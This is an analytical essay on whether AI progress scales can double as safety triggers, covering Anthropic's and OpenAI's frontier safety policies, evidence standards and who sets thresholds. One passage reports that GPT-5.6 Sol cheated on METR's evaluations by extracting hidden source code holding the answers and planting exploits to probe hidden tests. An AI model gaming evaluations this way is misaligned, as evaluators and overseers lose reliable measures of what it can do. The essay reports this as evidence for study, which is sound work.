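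Replicating without help is the clearest case in the changelog of a milestone that failed as a trigger. The ability is impressive and sounds alarming, but Anthropic chose it before working out what harm would follow at that level. Once Anthropic had done so, the required response no longer seemed to fit. The ability remained useful as a sign of progress and as a reason to look more closely.

Anthropic had promised to define the tests for each ASL by the time it developed models at the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, explaining that "Capability Thresholds do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same update split the threshold for AI research into two and added one for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Models may not cross these thresholds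 in a fixed order. A model might automate a junior researcher's job long before it was any use to a state's weapons scientists, or the other way round, and a single numbered scale would have to put one of these abilities first.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger from novices comes from many people getting unfiltered access, which a widely shared jailbreak is more likely to cause than a theft. The danger from automated research mainly involves sabotage by the AI within the company, so theft wasn't central there either. Critics could reasonably suspect that a lighter standard also suited the company, but the reasoning depends on who would cause the harm and how, which a percentile doesn't measure.

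In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic went further and stopped attaching fixed lists of controls to future capability levels, calling such lists "overly rigid". It still uses ASLs to refer to the protections on its existing models. For future capabilities, it now describes the argument a developer should be able to make. For non-novel weapons, a frontier developer should make a strong argument that users and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using its products or by stealing the model.

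This made the response less definite as the conditions became more specific. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. GovAI notes that in its first policy Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if adequate mitigations weren't ready in time. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and that flexibility is now the policy's fundamental design principle. Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

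The criticism matters for definitions as well as for trust in the company. A threshold that commits nobody to anything when crossed is only a milestone, even if its description is alarming. Anthropic's thresholds haven't reached that point, since the company promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. But a threshold is a trigger only if crossing it creates a definite duty, however carefully it specifies the actor, harm and baseline.

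### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's levels

OpenAI defines its two capability levels by danger, not by comparison with people. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines a High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. OpenAI tracks three areas separately: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model can be High in biology and below High in cybersecurity, so it doesn't need an overall grade.

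OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before the company deploys a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. "High" has a different technical meaning in each area but brings the same kind of duty, so the levels provide a common way to describe obligations across areas.

Shared wording is only as useful as the duties attached to it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High standard "super vague" because OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without making clear how much assurance would be enough. Anthropic's "strong argument" has a similar problem.

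OpenAI's choice of what to track also shows why a trigger list can't simply copy a list of impressive abilities. It tracks a capability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Gradual job losses could be severe and still not qualify, though the abilities that cause them would belong on a progress scale. OpenAI made autonomous replication and adaptation a research category, which means it doesn't yet meet the tests for tracking. Anthropic had similarly demoted it six months earlier. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework altogether, to be handled through usage rules and investigations of misuse, although this didn't change how well any model could persuade people.

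The two companies' lists also differ. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance, or independently find unknown flaws in secure systems. Anthropic's 2026 table has no separate row for cyberattacks. A model that improved only at hacking could therefore trigger new duties at OpenAI but none under Anthropic's table, even if both companies measured its skill identically.

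In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for a forthcoming model, Astra. Before making a final determination, it paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The definition of Critical does not require a human attacker, since the danger includes the model carrying out an attack largely by itself. Requiring every trigger to specify an actor makes sense for misuse, where a novice and a state programme need different amounts of help, but it fits badly where the AI system itself might do the damage.

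That month OpenAI also said it was rewriting the framework. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company's reason was that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the document, much of which dates from 2023. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest published one as of late November 2026. In the meantime, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. Reviewers consider both the model's capabilities and its access. The move to wider use prompts the review, even if the model's place on a capability scale hasn't changed.

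OpenAI's own triggers don't all share a definition either. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those in the EU's AI Act, depends on legal thresholds for computing power. OpenAI explains that its separate Preparedness Framework does not depend on those thresholds and may define catastrophic risk differently. If one company needs two definitions for two sets of safety duties, neither is likely to fit neatly when used to describe progress to the public.

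The triggers in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, called critical capability levels, also apply to particular dangerous capabilities and are separate from the company's AGI levels.

The competitive situation can also change the response. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it confirms that the risk landscape has changed, admits the adjustment publicly and doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Anthropic promises to delay highly capable models if it has a significant lead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own fall short. Such clauses are sensible in a safeguard policy but would make no sense on a progress scale.

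### A trigger based on general progress

The strongest counterexample to the view that milestones and triggers need separate definitions is Anthropic's threshold for automated research and development (R&D), which the company revised in July 2026. The threshold covers AI that dramatically accelerates research in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. For now, Anthropic assesses it only for research on AI itself.

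Anthropic can cross the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other depends on the speed of progress in "AI aggregate capabilities", which is a general measure, with no weapon or hacking skill in it. Anthropic has to observe or expect a rate at least double both of the following:

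- the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI to the research
- the fastest rate it has seen without them, sustained over at least three generations of models

The policy explains doubling with an example. If a company triples its computing power and also makes its algorithms three times as efficient in a year, it has scaled up by 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling that rate means making two years' progress in one, which is 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. So it's easiest to work with logarithms. If *g* is the logarithm of the actual yearly scale-up, *e* the logarithm of the scale-up expected without AI, and *f* the logarithm of the fastest one seen without AI, the condition on speed is

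*g* ≥ 2 × max(*e*, *f*).

Four invented cases show how this works.

| Case | Fastest past year without AI | Expected this year without AI | Actual | Condition on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up research | 9× | 9× | 81× | Met |
| AI helps, but less | 9× | 9× | 27× | Not met, 1.5 times the rate |
| The company buys much more computing power | 9× | 81× | 81× | Not met, progress is no faster than expected |
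| AI makes up for a slowdown elsewhere | 9× | 3× | 9× | Not met, double the expected rate but only equal to the past one |

#### The clause on cause

It must also be plausible that the doubling in speed is substantially due to the automation of research or engineering, and not to other factors such as more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. The trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration if it continues.

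Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. If the company knew this exactly, the gap between expected and actual progress would be AI's contribution, and the clause on cause would be almost redundant. Since the company can't know it, the clause makes it consider other explanations directly. "Plausible" is a fairly low bar, which suits a warning.

The clause is also difficult to apply when causes overlap. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup of 2025 but also called AI models "a key factor in the faster trends continuing". That makes it unclear which period should be the baseline. Suppose progress on an index used to run at 10 points a year, rose to 15 for reasons unrelated to AI, and then reached 24 as AI took over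 more of the research. The latest rate is 2.4 times the first but only 1.6 times the second. If the middle period lasted three model generations without significant help from AI, it sets the baseline, and the threshold is still some way off.

#### Constant progress

The last row of the table is the case that Anthropic discussed when it revised the threshold. Suppose that ordinary sources of progress are contributing less and less, perhaps because computing power is growing more slowly, and AI tools make up the whole difference. Progress is dramatically faster than it would be without AI, but the trend on a chart is unchanged. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because if the slowdown from other factors keeps cancelling the gains from AI, there may be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue instead of accelerating.

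That is defensible for a threshold meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones at an increasing pace. But the company in this example gets half of its progress, measured in logarithms, from AI, and the flat trend could quickly turn into acceleration if computing power started growing again. Someone mainly worried about humans losing control of the research would probably want a trigger here. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI could address some of that worry, since it depends on how heavily people rely on a system and what the system can access.

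Anthropic says the automated R&D threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had already revised the details in April 2026. Most of the trouble lies in identifying the cause and the baseline, while the general measure is easier, so two corrections in four months don't necessarily discredit the idea.

#### What happened in November 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

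An index meant to describe progress now provided evidence for a safeguard decision. This shared measurement worked in that outsiders could examine the same quantity and argue about it. But 2 is well inside the estimate's interval, so the estimate couldn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed it, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that METR derived a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's own report, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

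On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market launch, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had published a system card (a document on a model's abilities and safety) for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

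The two statements are compatible because the threshold can apply to a company's trajectory as well as to a model. Suppose ordinary progress on a general index is 14 points a year, and two companies each release a model that scores 170. A year earlier, one company's best model scored 156 and the other's scored 142. A progress scale gives both new models the same grade, but only the company that gained 28 points has doubled the ordinary pace. So even this trigger, the one most like a milestone, depends on the company's rate of progress, which a model's level doesn't show.

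Unlike a trigger based on ability, a trigger based on speed can also miss a company that chooses to go slower than it could. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared AI progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He suggested driving at 90 and using the rest of the gain to build the model in the right way. Taken literally, 90 is only 1.5 times the old speed, so a company that slowed down like this might never observe a doubling, even though it could speed up whenever it chose. Slower progress reduces the immediate danger, but if the concern is what a company's AI could do to the pace of research, the unused speed matters too, and Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect," doesn't clearly cover it.

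Anthropic's response to crossing the threshold is more definite than critics of the policy might expect, though still incomplete. The company must now get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and has significant redactions. It also plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, and pursue ambitious security research. Zinner quotes the company as still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. UA.News, relaying a TechCrunch report from before the determination, reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* that Anthropic was considering a policy change to keep humans in control of frontier development. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Amodei wrote on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced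 models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause fits the purpose of the threshold, but that doesn't prove the threshold caused it.

### Separate definitions or extra clauses

A trigger can use the definition of a milestone, as the automated R&D threshold does. Its condition includes a rate of general progress, to which Anthropic added clauses about cause, baseline and direction. The novel weapons threshold is similarly built around a comparison to leading specialists.

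Adding clauses to a milestone doesn't always make it a good trigger, though. One check is to delete the human comparison or general measure from the trigger and see what is left. Without aggregate capabilities, the speed condition for automated R&D can't be measured, and without the comparison to specialists, the novel weapons threshold loses most of its content. But if someone built the non-novel weapons threshold by adding a novice, a weapon, a baseline and a set of safeguards to "at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks", deleting the percentile would improve it, because the percentile would only exempt dangerous models with mediocre general skills.

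Runaway AI progress is a danger of general progress itself, so the definition of its trigger should include a general measure. The risk of a novice making a weapon depends on one kind of help, which the trigger has to define directly. A descriptive scale could still include a separate line for "significantly helps novices make weapons", and the description and the trigger would then share a condition word for word. That is a reasonable way to report progress on dangerous abilities, but it gives up the single general level, which was most of the appeal of having one scale. The duties that follow from the trigger would also still have to be written separately.

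## Whether they can share a standard of evidence

A scale and a trigger can describe an ability in the same words and still lead to different conclusions about whether a model has it, because whoever applies them has to decide how much evidence is enough and what to conclude when there isn't enough.

### Two burdens of proof

Morris and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a system has reached a level. The system has to pass most of the benchmark, including new tasks that testers add. Testers only have to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately to reject the claim. Once a system has earned the level, they would ignore any undiscovered failures, because those would be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

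Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden on the other side, because the company would treat a model as over a dangerous threshold unless it could show that the model was unlikely to reach it. To show this, Anthropic had to:

- map the most likely and serious threats, and argue that it hadn't left out any that carried substantial risk
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, and check that a badly designed test wasn't the reason it failed
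- try to draw out the model's best performance, using versions without safety training and considering the tools, prompts and fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) that a realistic attacker could get
- forecast, informally, whether more training or better techniques would improve the results before the next round of tests

Testers applying the Levels of AGI have to search hard for failures, while Anthropic's testers had to do the same for successes. Missing a failure does little harm to a progress report, but testers who miss a success could miss the ability that the trigger was meant to detect.

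### One model under both rules

A hypothetical scale has a line for coaching beginners through laboratory work and a safeguard trigger based on the same ability. A 50-problem test measures this ability, and skilled technicians typically solve 40. One model solves 22 problems as released. A version without safety training solves 29, and adding search tools and expert prompts raises its score to 36. Researchers expect better techniques to bring the score to between 37 and 42 before the next round of tests.

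Morris and colleagues wrote their rule for general levels, but it works the same way for a single line. Technicians can typically solve several problems that the model can't solve even at its best, so it doesn't get credit for the ability on the scale. The forecast doesn't matter here because the scale measures demonstrated ability. Under Anthropic's rule, the company has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold. A score four below the technicians', with a forecast that overlaps theirs, doesn't show this, so the model gets ASL-3 protections.

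The people who maintain the scale and the company's safety team could agree on the facts and still reach opposite conclusions about what to do. For example, both might think there is a 30% chance that the model already has the ability, perhaps because the researchers missed a technique.

### Where the cut-off comes from

A short calculation shows why both conclusions can be right. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *F* the cost of a false alarm (protecting a model that didn't need it) and *M* the cost of a miss (failing to protect one that did). Adding safeguards has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and leaving them off has an expected cost of *pM*. Adding them is cheaper when

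(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 20, the cut-off is a 1/21 chance, or about 5%, that a model has the ability. For the model with a 30% chance, the expected harm is 0.7 units with safeguards and 6 without them, so it gets safeguards although it probably doesn't need them.

| Cost of a miss, if a false alarm costs 1 | Add safeguards when the probability exceeds |
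|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1% |

The same formula works for a progress chart, but the harm from each kind of error is different. Wrongly crediting a model with an ability is about as bad as wrongly denying that it has one, so the cut-off is around 50% and a model at 30% falls below it. If exaggerated claims were three times as harmful as overly modest ones, the cut-off would rise to 75%. Morris and colleagues' rule is closer to this stricter cut-off, but a model at 30% falls below both.

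The formula assumes that safeguards prevent all the harm, which they don't. If they prevent only a fraction *r* of it, the cut-off becomes *F* / (*F* + *rM*). With *F* = 1 and *M* = 20 as before, the cut-off is about 9% if safeguards prevent half the harm and 33% if they prevent a tenth of it. In the second case, the 30% model would no longer get safeguards. So the amount of evidence needed to trigger safeguards should depend on how well they work, which has no bearing on whether a description is accurate.

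The hard part is putting numbers on the consequences, and developers mostly haven't tried. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores involve judgement and cover only written policies, which may not match what companies do. Still, Anthropic's 2025 policy had the same gap. It required a model to be "sufficiently below" a threshold, so an outsider couldn't tell whether a 3% chance that the model had the ability would have been low enough.

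### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first used the precautionary rule in this way in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 had performed clearly better on key tests than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had not needed those protections. In its report on the decision, Anthropic said it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3, although it had not determined that the model required it. Anthropic added in its announcement that it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

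If a descriptive scale had copied the decision and further tests had then cleared Opus 4, the scale would have had to show a drop in capability that never happened. Some people read the decision as a description anyway. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Obsolete article critical of the company, said Anthropic had announced that Opus 4 had reached ASL-3, then explained in the next sentence that the company hadn't determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections.

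Evidence can also be too weak for either purpose. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to make a strong case that it was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

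A model in that zone gets safeguards under the precautionary rule but no credit on the scale. That works well for a company deciding about its own product, but is less useful for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help it convince other companies and governments to act, but found that its own uncertainty made its public case weak. A government that wants to impose safeguards on companies that object to them may need evidence closer to what a descriptive scale requires, even though the danger is the same.

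Not all triggers use the precautionary rule of treating a model as over the line when the company can't show that it is below. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, no longer makes that general commitment. Its automated research threshold is met "if we determine" that one of its conditions holds, while its threshold for misaligned AI covers systems for which serious sabotage is "plausible". A 30% chance would probably count as plausible but wouldn't support a determination. Much of the burden of proof now comes after someone has decided that a threshold applies. The policy recommends that developers above a threshold make a strong argument that catastrophe is unlikely.

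### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

So far, describing progress and triggering safeguards have relied on the same test results, interpreted differently. They may also need different results. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A harness is the software that presents the tasks to a model, passes on its actions and manages what it can remember.

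The standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses the model provider's own context-management features. For Astra, these features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
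|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The better figure for comparing models from different companies is 62.7%, which comes from ARC Prize's standard harness. ARC Prize describes that harness as an "apples-to-apples comparison" and thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison that mixed harnesses. It set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. On that harness, Astra's lead was about 55 points, not 92. TNW admitted that its own launch coverage had made the same mistake.

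OpenAI disagrees about which conditions suit comparisons. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), published before Astra's release, pointed out that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI turned on its own settings for keeping reasoning and condensing conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because they best match real-world use.

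OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's later run with Astra supports OpenAI's claim that the settings matter. The claim also resembles Morris and colleagues' view that benchmarks should approximate deployed performance. A descriptive scale can reasonably report either how models compare on equal terms or how well each works as a product. ARC Prize now publishes both figures, labeled.

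A developer making a safeguard decision has no such choice. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure dangerous skills, but if it tested hacking, the developer couldn't cite 62.7% as evidence that the model lacked the skill, because a customer could use the provider's context management as easily as ARC Prize did. The developer should use the highest score from any setup that an attacker could plausibly build. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness that let it write and run its own code, and a safeguard test would need to include tools like that too.

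Picking the best of many runs overstates typical performance, because some of the best scores are partly luck. This bias is a fault when describing progress but fairly sensible when deciding on safeguards, since an attacker can also try many setups and keep the one that works.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rules can matter as much as the test conditions. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model often cheated, and METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

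| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

A progress chart should use the first figure, because it follows the rule that METR applied to other models. By that figure, Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The figure is also useful to a manager who wants to know how much honest work to expect from the model. However, METR thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a change in wording could change the figure even if the model's ability stayed the same.

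A rule-out can't use the first figure. When Sol cheats on a 20-hour task, METR marks a failure, but the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting the run as a success would also be wrong, because finding the answer in a hidden file doesn't show that the model could have written it. For someone deciding whether Sol could automate AI research, the run is closer to missing data, which favors the middle figure. But discarding the cheating runs left no results for several of the most informative long tasks. The interval's upper end is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, so this estimate can't rule out much.

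The cheating may be some of the best evidence METR collected about a different danger, that a model might break out of its restrictions. A run in which a model attacks the hidden tests is informative about that danger, although it counts as a failure on the progress chart.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models. That is a reasonable judgement, but the trend is weak evidence that a model is below a threshold, because a trigger is partly meant to catch models that depart from the trend, as Claude Mythos Preview had done in hacking two months earlier.

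### Two cut-offs on one measurement

A supporter of a single scale could accept all this and reply that two standards of evidence don't require two measurements. The developer could test a model once and publish the result with its uncertainty. People describing progress would use the central estimate, and people deciding on safeguards would act at a lower score. If both groups agreed that the model had a 30% chance of having the dangerous ability, each could apply its own cut-off.

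One measurement can serve both purposes when the model is far from danger. METR estimated that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors, partly because nothing else about how OpenAI trained and used it had changed in a way that mattered for risk. A chart could show the central estimate. If the trigger for safeguards were a hypothetical eight hours, a cautious regulator could also be satisfied, because the whole interval is below that. If the trigger were four hours, the central estimate would be below it but the interval would include it, so the measurement could still describe progress but couldn't rule out that the model had reached the trigger.

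Anthropic's 2025 checkpoint for two-to-eight-hour software tasks was a similar shortcut. The company accepted that a model below the checkpoint had not crossed either threshold for automating AI research, because a model that fails at half a day's work can't replace a full-time researcher. The shortcut stops working as models improve. Sol's lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, is already past that range, and a developer with a model like that has to test directly for the ability to automate AI research.

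A buffer is another way of setting two cut-offs on one measurement. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities could emerge unexpectedly. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold buffer, but the company removed it in October 2024, explaining that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer between current models and a threshold should be. A developer that doesn't know how far its tests understate a model's ability can't choose the margin with confidence.

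Suppose a regulator tests models only on the standard harness and wants to catch any that could score 90% with better software. Astra at low reasoning effort scores 17.5% on the standard harness and 98% on the other, so the cut-off would have to be 17.5% or lower. But the regulator could learn this only by running the second harness, and with that result it would no longer need to guess from the first. The right correction for the next model might be completely different. Sol's score also rose when OpenAI changed the settings, but only to 38.3%.

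The reply therefore fails when comparison needs fixed test conditions and precaution needs the most thorough elicitation possible. If one company spends a month drawing out its model's best performance and another spends a day, the gap between their scores partly reflects the difference in effort. Requiring equal effort makes the comparison fair, but an attacker won't stop at that limit.

Developers could avoid the conflict by testing every model as thoroughly as possible and using the results for both jobs. This would be expensive, and the results might not separate the best models. With the provider's context management, Astra's six scores all fell between 96.7% and 99.9%, so another model in that range would be hard to rank against it. Tests for safeguards also have to change as attackers learn new techniques. When Anthropic stopped committing to particular tests in 2024, it said that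 its most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. Morris and colleagues also want their benchmark to grow, but only through an agreed process for adding tasks. Older models would then need retesting to keep comparisons fair.

Publishing a probability instead of a score would remove much of this difficulty, because a probability can take account of how hard the testers tried. Two companies that did very different amounts of testing could each state the chance that their model has the ability. The probabilities would be harder to check than test scores, and a company with little evidence might be tempted to report a low one. The maintainers of a progress scale would also have to produce careful estimates for hundreds of tasks, even though a mistake on most of them would do little harm.

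## Who should define and assign the levels

Developers currently decide both how advanced their own models are and whether those models need more protection. The argument for giving these decisions to different bodies is partly that a developer has reason to overstate its progress and understate the need for protection, so a shared scale puts both pressures on one judgement. It is also that researchers can determine what a system does, but whoever is accountable for the consequences should choose how much danger to accept.

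### Opposed incentives

Suppose one scale both ranks models and assigns duties, and a developer could plausibly put its new model at Level 3 or Level 4. Level 4 would impress customers and investors but require stronger security, an outside audit and perhaps a delay. A company about to raise money may lean towards Level 4, while one about to lose customers to a rival's launch may lean towards Level 3. Outsiders who see only the published level can't tell whether the company's incentives pushed it up or down.

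With separate scales for progress and safeguards, readers at least know the likely direction of a company's bias, which is toward generous claims of progress and optimistic safety findings. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes both interests in the debate over AGI, where claiming that AGI has arrived helps a company raise money and denying it reduces the company's exposure to regulation. It also warns that having an interest doesn't show that a company acted on it.

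Using one scale for both purposes gives a developer a reason not to exaggerate, because calling a model Level 4 obliges it to pay for Level 4 protections. This makes the claim more believable, but the incentives to overstate and understate the level cancel only if they are equal. If the label is worth $200 million in sales and the duties cost $50 million, the developer gains $150 million by claiming the level. If the duties also delay the launch and cost $1 billion in all, it loses $800 million.

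Both motives were present in November 2026, when Anthropic announced in its stock market filing that it had met its automated research threshold. Meeting the threshold brought duties, but investors could also read it as good news about how quickly the company's products would improve. The public record doesn't show that this appeal to investors influenced the decision, but someone who read only the filing would have struggled to tell whether the announcement was a candid warning or a selling point.

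### Who chooses the cut-off

Even a completely honest developer might choose the wrong cut-off, because it loses sales and time from a false alarm, while other people bear most of the harm from a miss. The right cut-off is still *F* / (*F* + *M*), where the total losses are again 1 for a false alarm and 20 for a miss.

| Who decides | Cost it counts for a false alarm | Cost it counts for a miss | Adds safeguards above |
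|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts every cost | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| A developer that bears a tenth of the harm from a miss | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| A regulator that bears a tenth of the cost of a false alarm | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |

Everyone except the developer would require safeguards for a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous, even though nobody disagrees about the evidence. The regulator is biased too, because people blame it for a disaster but rarely for delaying a useful product. Moving the decision to a regulator therefore replaces one bias with another. The case for preferring the regulator's bias is that the people who would suffer the harm have some say, through elections and courts, over how the regulator behaves.

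Aguirre proposes strict liability, which could correct the developer's cut-off while leaving the decision with the developer. If the developer had to pay for half the harm, its cut-off would fall to about 9%. But no company could pay for a pandemic, so liability works least well for the most serious dangers.

Researchers can't always settle what a system does. ARC Prize and OpenAI, for instance, disagreed about which test conditions were right for comparing models. Agreement is even harder for AGI because its definitions use different criteria. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* examines the claim that the AI systems of 2023 to 2025 were already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult on many tasks. The claim could hold under a definition based on task performance, but it failed under definitions based on a full profile of human abilities or on how efficiently a system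 learns. The evidence was inconclusive under a definition based on replacing workers.

A progress scale therefore also involves value judgements. The premise still holds in a weaker form, because other researchers can repeat a test and check the score, but nobody can check a tolerance for risk that way.

### Who can change the Levels of AGI

The same study examines who controls each definition as well as what it measures. It notes that the Levels of AGI have no set procedure for revision, and that the laboratory behind them has an interest in their adoption and in how they rate the systems it evaluates. Nobody certifies a system's level beyond the assessments in the Levels of AGI paper, and outsiders have no way to appeal.

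Letting a laboratory define the levels does little harm while they are only a vocabulary. When Morris and colleagues renamed the Virtuoso level in 2025, nobody's obligations changed. If a law had required an audit of every Virtuoso system, the new name would have caused confusion, and moving the percentile that defines the level would have changed the duties of the laboratory's competitors.

Legislators could avoid this by writing one dated version of a scale into law and deciding for themselves whether to adopt later ones. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* describes a similar position, the "contesting taker", in which a state uses someone else's definition but keeps the ability to dispute it and refuse revisions. The laboratory could still write the scale, as long as a public body controlled its legal effect. But a frozen version goes out of date, and a legislature would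 struggle to keep up with changes as frequent as Anthropic's to its automated research threshold.

### Who decides now

Under Anthropic's policy of July 2026, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which covers the models' abilities, the protections around them and the overall danger. Other staff criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and development or deployment goes ahead. After deciding, they tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees. Both bodies must approve the report only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

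External review is mandatory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the automated research threshold, and if the public version omits too much for an outside reader to meaningfully judge the company's conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review in other cases. It must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can disagree in public but can't overrule the decision. About once a year, a separate outside check covers whether the company followed its own procedures, but not whether its judgements were right.

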